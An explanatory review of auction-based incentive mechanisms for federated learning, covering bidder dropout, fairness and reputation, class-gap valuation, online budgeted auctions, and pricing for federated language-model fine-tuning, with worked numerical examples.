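Training takes many rounds, and designs such as FMore and FL-Market hold a new auction in each one, so the buyer needs enough data owners to keep bidding. Owners who distrust the auctioneer or keep losing can drop out.

### When the losers leave

Suppose a buyer hires two owners in every round, and five owners with equally good data have costs of 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12. The two cheapest always win, and each receives the critical payment of 6. The owner whose cost is 6 never earns anything and eventually leaves, which raises the critical payment to 9. If the owner whose cost is 9 also leaves, the payment rises to 12, and the buyer pays 24 per round for work that used to cost it 12. Keeping the third owner in the auction would have saved the buyer at least 6 per round, even though that owner never trained anything.

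Lee and Hoh (2009), in *Sell Your Experiences*, call this an incentive cost explosion. They worked at Nokia on crowd-sensing, where a service buys fresh readings from people's phones in every period, such as traffic speeds or noise levels. In their simulated auction, winners receive their own bids. A seller who wins either raises its bid by 10% or leaves it alone, and a seller who loses lowers its bid by 20%, though never below its cost. A seller leaves when

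$$\frac{e + \beta}{p\,t + \beta} < 0.5,$$

where $e$ is what it has earned so far, $t$ its cost per round, $p$ the number of rounds it has taken part in, and $\beta$ its patience, a number between 3 and 7. Once the expensive sellers have gone, the others keep winning and keep raising their bids. Lee and Hoh warn that truthful auctions such as Vickrey's can make the problem worse. That fits the example above, where the price jumps as soon as a loser leaves, while winners who receive their own bids need several rounds to push them up.

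Their remedy is to add a fixed credit to a seller's account after each lost round and subtract the accumulated credit from the seller's bid when ranking the sellers. A winner still receives its full bid, and its credit returns to zero. With a credit of 1 per loss, a seller who bids 9 when the others win at 5 wins after five losses and receives 9. The buyer overpays in that round to keep a competitor who holds down everyone else's bids. Lee and Hoh also tell sellers who have left what the highest winning price was, since some of them would work for that price, but hide it from active bidders.

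Lee and Hoh's simulations start with 100 sellers whose costs average 5, and the service buys 20 readings in each of 2,000 rounds. Compared with paying a fixed price to randomly chosen sellers, the auction cut the cost of keeping 20 sellers active by 28% when sellers' costs followed a bell curve, 45% when they were evenly spread, and 63% when most were low and a few very high. The abstract's "more than 60%" is the largest of these three savings.

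The simulated sellers are very impatient. One with a cost of 5 who hasn't won yet leaves after one or two rounds. This may be realistic for crowd-sensing, where people collect their readings before they know whether anyone will pay for them. A seller who loses a federated learning auction usually hasn't trained anything yet and has spent only the effort of bidding, so prices would probably climb more slowly. If the credit is too large, the service hires sellers so expensive that they leave anyway. The best size depends on the sellers' costs, which the service doesn't know, and Lee and Hoh leave that choice to future work.

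### Fairness to owners who lose

Shi, Yu and Leung (2021), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, found that most research favoured the party running the training and overlooked the data owners, who may take part less if they feel unfairly treated. Tang and Yu (2025), in *Fairness-aware reverse auction-based federated learning*, address this by adjusting each owner's chance of selection according to its reputation and how often it has taken part. They use Lyapunov optimisation, a method for meeting long-run targets by tracking each shortfall and giving it more weight as it grows.

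On four datasets, the design beat the best of six alternatives by 23.31% on fairness and by about 2% on both cost and accuracy. A fairness score matters to a buyer mainly if it predicts that data owners will stay, and whether they stay depends on what else they could do with their time and data.

Data owners who are paid too little could move to another marketplace. Tang and Yu, in *Reputation-aware Revenue Allocation for Auction-based Federated Learning*, call the usual assumption of a single marketplace unrealistic and simulate several that compete for the same owners. An owner is satisfied with a job if it earned at least its own past average. After $s$ satisfying and $u$ unsatisfying jobs, a marketplace's reputation with that owner is $(s+1)/(s+u+2)$, so seven good experiences and one bad one give 0.8. Each marketplace decides how much of the buyers' money to pass on to owners, and adjusts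 that share as owners come and go. In the simulations, Tang and Yu's strategy for setting the share attracted almost twice as many owners as the best alternative and brought in 49% more revenue.

### Buying the data the model still lacks

Hiring the same cheap owners in every round also means training on the same data. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, designed an auction, with vehicles in mind, that counts how many examples of each class the model has trained on so far. If a model for reading road signs has seen 900 stop signs, 500 speed limits and 100 level crossings, the gaps between each class and the most common one are 0, 400 and 800. An owner's value in the current round is

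$$0.95^{v} \sum_z \sigma\,u_z\,d_z\,l,$$

where $d_z$ is the owner's number of examples of class $z$, $l$ the number of passes over its data, $\sigma$ a scaling constant, and $v$ the number of rounds the owner has already won. The worth of each example, $u_z$, depends on the gap. It is highest when the owner has about the amount of data that the gap calls for, and lower when it has much more or much less. The factor in front reduces the value of frequent winners. An owner who has won ten times is worth only 60% as much as a newcomer with the same data.

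The server then chooses the owners, their passes and their share of the bandwidth to maximise total value minus energy costs. Each winner pays a deposit before training and collects a standard reward afterwards. The server sets the deposit so that the reward minus the deposit equals the winner's VCG payment. If the reward is 200 and the VCG payment is 60, the deposit is 140. A winner who quits during training loses the deposit.

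The table shows the final accuracy when owners had uneven mixes of classes. The server hired 10 of 100 owners in each round, except for the traffic signs, where it hired 4 of 20.

| Data | Auction | Auction without the 0.95 factor | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.2% | 97.0% | 92.4% |
| Clothing images | 83.5% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Colour photographs | 56.7% | 51.1% | 54.5% |
| Traffic signs | 81.5% | 81.3% | 73.5% |

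On the colour photographs, the auction without the factor did worse than random choice. Tan and colleagues explain that owners with little data rarely won without it, so the model missed what was new in their data. When the classes were divided differently, the factor changed accuracy by little more than one percentage point in either direction, so it seems to matter mainly when the task is hard and the data very uneven.

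Tan and colleagues prove that honest bidding is best within a round, but over several rounds an owner may do better by losing on purpose. Suppose an owner would gain 1 by winning now, and the server will value its data at 60 in the next round. Winning now would cut that value to 57 and the next payment by 3, so the owner does better to overbid now and wait.

The data counts are a bigger problem, because the server calculates an owner's value from figures that the owner submits. A VCG payment rises one for one with the value of the winner's data, and under this formula an invented extra class almost always adds value. Owners can therefore profit from false figures without knowing which classes the model lacks, although Tan and colleagues argue that they would need to know this.

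### Owners who arrive late

These auctions assume that everyone is present when bidding opens, but phones and vehicles come and go. Zhang, Wu and Pan (2022), in *Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint*, let owners join at any round of a task with a fixed budget:

1. Before training starts, the buyer applies Singer's budget rule to the owners who have arrived, ranking them by bid per unit of reputation. In the experiments, it sets aside 35% of the budget for this.
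2. A scrambled version of each owner's identity number puts the owner in one of two groups, so owners can't choose their group.
3. Before every later round, the buyer uses the bids in each group to calculate a price limit per unit of reputation, and applies that limit to the other group.
4. The buyer hires owners whose bids are within their limit, starting with the most reputable, while the group's half of the budget lasts. It pays them the limit, not their bids, for all remaining rounds. If the limit rises later, it tops up their pay.

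Suppose the limit is 5 and six rounds remain. An owner with a reputation of 0.8 who bids 3 per round asks for 3.75 per unit of reputation, which is below the limit, so the buyer hires it and pays 0.8 × 5 = 4 per round, or 24 in total. If the limit rises to 6 in the next round, the owner receives another 0.8 for each of the five rounds left, for a total of 28.

An owner's bid can't change its own limit, which comes from the other group, and the top-ups remove the reason to arrive later. A simpler design would reject the earliest owners and use their bids only to learn about prices, but then nobody would want to come first. The proof that owners bid honestly holds only while there is enough money. When money is running low, an owner whose cost is just above the limit might underbid to get in before it runs out, hoping that a top-up will cover the loss.

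Zhang and colleagues tested the auction with 30 owners. Half had perfectly labelled images, and the others had correct labels on 70%, 40% or 10% of their images. The table gives the share of hired owners whose labels were perfect. RRAFL is the reputation auction described earlier, which collects all the bids before selecting owners.

| Method | Digits | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| Online auction | 100% | 94% |
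| RRAFL | 100% | 90% |
| Random choice | 48% | 48% |
| Lowest bids first | 33% | 33% |

The online auction lost nothing by hiring owners as they arrived, probably because it could already identify those with good labels from their reputations in earlier tasks. Choosing the lowest bids did poorly in large part because of how the simulation set owners' prices. Owners with perfect labels ask for between 0.40 and 0.60 per round, and those with 10% correct labels ask for between 0.10 and 0.30, so the worst data is always cheaper than the best. This is realistic if owners pay people to label carefully, but less so for phones, where training on wrong labels uses as much battery as training on right ones.

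### Hiring only when the model falls behind

A buyer can save part of its budget for later rounds, as in *Hire When You Need to*. After every round, the buyer compares the model's improvement with a target. The buyer hires only at the lowest bid while the model is on track, and hires data owners with a reputation of at least 0.7 when the model falls behind.

A running tally determines how much the buyer spends. Suppose hiring all the reputable owners costs 6, and the buyer spends 2 in a round in which the model misses its target. The tally rises from 0 to 6 − 2 = 4. In the next round, the buyer may spend the tally plus the cost of the reputable owners, minus a constant that the experiments set to 1. Here that is 4 + 6 − 1 = 9, if the buyer has saved that much.

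An owner's reputation depends on how often its model did at least as well as the previous shared model. An owner without a record starts at 0.5, and two good rounds with no bad ones raise the score to about 0.75, so a low-priced newcomer can qualify quickly. An owner whose data covers only a few classes has a harder time, even if the buyer needs exactly those classes, because its model may do badly on the others.

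In tests with a budget of 400 and 80 rounds, this approach cost less than RRAFL and did slightly better on the combined measure of accuracy and cost.

| Data | Gradual hiring | RRAFL | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 358.87 | 396.91 | 10% |
| Clothing images | 290.60 | 386.99 | 25% |
| Letters and digits | 238.88 | 375.46 | 36% |

The average saving is about 24%. The 33.65% in the abstract is RRAFL's extra spending as a percentage of the cheaper method's cost.

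The argument that owners bid honestly here is weak. Winners are paid what they bid, and the buyer announces all the bids to all participants, so a winner can see how much more to ask for next time. *Hire When You Need to* predicts that competition will lower bids over the rounds, but that depends on the losers staying. In Lee and Hoh's simulations, losers dropped out and the remaining bidders raised their prices.

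### Can people name a price?

All the theorems about honest bidding assume that an owner knows its cost. Software could calculate the energy part of that cost. In Tan and colleagues' simulations, an owner with the weakest radio link and a tenth of the bandwidth uses about 12 joules to send its update, and training adds little unless the owner makes many passes over its data. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, 12 joules cost about a millionth of a dollar. Few people would take part for that amount. They would also want to be paid for the inconvenience and the loss of privacy, which software can't measure.

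Lee and Hoh point out that the price people want for their readings depends on the person, the kind of data, the time, the place and how useful they find the service they get in return. They criticise an earlier study, *How Much is Location Privacy Worth?* (Danezis, Lewis and Anderson, 2005), for putting a fixed price on people's data regardless of the situation. Yet in their own simulations, each seller's cost stays the same for 2,000 rounds.

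A data owner who can't name a cost might just copy the last winning price. The buyer would then learn little from the bids about who can do the work most cheaply, which is the main reason to hold an auction. Tang, Yu and Li (2024), in *Agent-oriented Joint Decision Support for Data Owners in Auction-based Federated Learning*, propose software that sets prices for the owner, decides which jobs to accept, and passes some of them on to other owners. Compared with the best of six other strategies, it raised utility by 28.77% and the accuracy of the resulting models by 2.64% on average. Someone still has to tell the software how willing the owner is to do more training. Passing jobs on could also undermine auctions that choose owners for their particular data, because the work might be done with someone else's data.

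The auctions in this section all used simulated sellers, so the results show what happens if people know their costs and respond to prices as the models assume, but not whether people do so.

### From small classifiers to language models

The models in these tests are also small, and the simulations sometimes understate their size. Tan and colleagues calculate the cost of sending an 8-megabit model, but one layer of their digit classifier has 1.6 million weights, or 51 megabits at 32 bits each.

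Owners who adapt a language model together usually send only part of it. With LoRA, they leave the original model unchanged and train small additional matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026), each transmission contains 128 × 8,192 numbers for every unit of rank, or 8.4 million numbers (268 megabits) at rank 8. At the speed in Tan and colleagues' simulations, sending them would take more than two minutes instead of four seconds. A lower rank uses fewer of the owner's resources, but the choice of rank noticeably affects the model's accuracy. Bids for this work would therefore need to state the rank, much as Le and colleagues' phone users state how thoroughly they will train.

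Buyers have a reason to pay for federated training. According to *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025), models that owners adapt alone on their own data score up to 7% worse than jointly trained ones on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But research on how to pay for this training has relied heavily on methods other than auctions. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists Stackelberg games, Shapley values and yardstick competition, and gives auctions no category of their own. Its list of obstacles includes that privacy loss is hard to quantify and that the parties know different things. A reverse auction helps with the unequal information, but each owner must still work out how much to charge for lost privacy.

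Some recent designs for language models don't use bids. *Privacy-Utility Trade-Off in Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats the balance between privacy and a useful model as a game that owners play over time. *WinFLoRA* (Kou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to updates that contain less privacy noise. An owner who accepts a larger privacy loss is thus rewarded with more influence over the shared model, which appeals to a hospital that wants to use the model but not to a phone owner who only wants money.

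Researchers have also built working software for both approaches. In *Hybrid Blockchain-Based Resource Trading System for Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues wrote a smart contract that runs a reverse auction among small servers belonging to different companies. The Gauntlet protocol, described in *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), uses a blockchain to pay anonymous participants according to how much their updates reduce a language model's errors. Gauntlet's participants contribute computing power before they know what they will earn, whereas the winner of an auction usually knows the price beforehand. But the network doesn't have to trust participants' claims about their data or hardware, which is a considerable advantage when they are anonymous.
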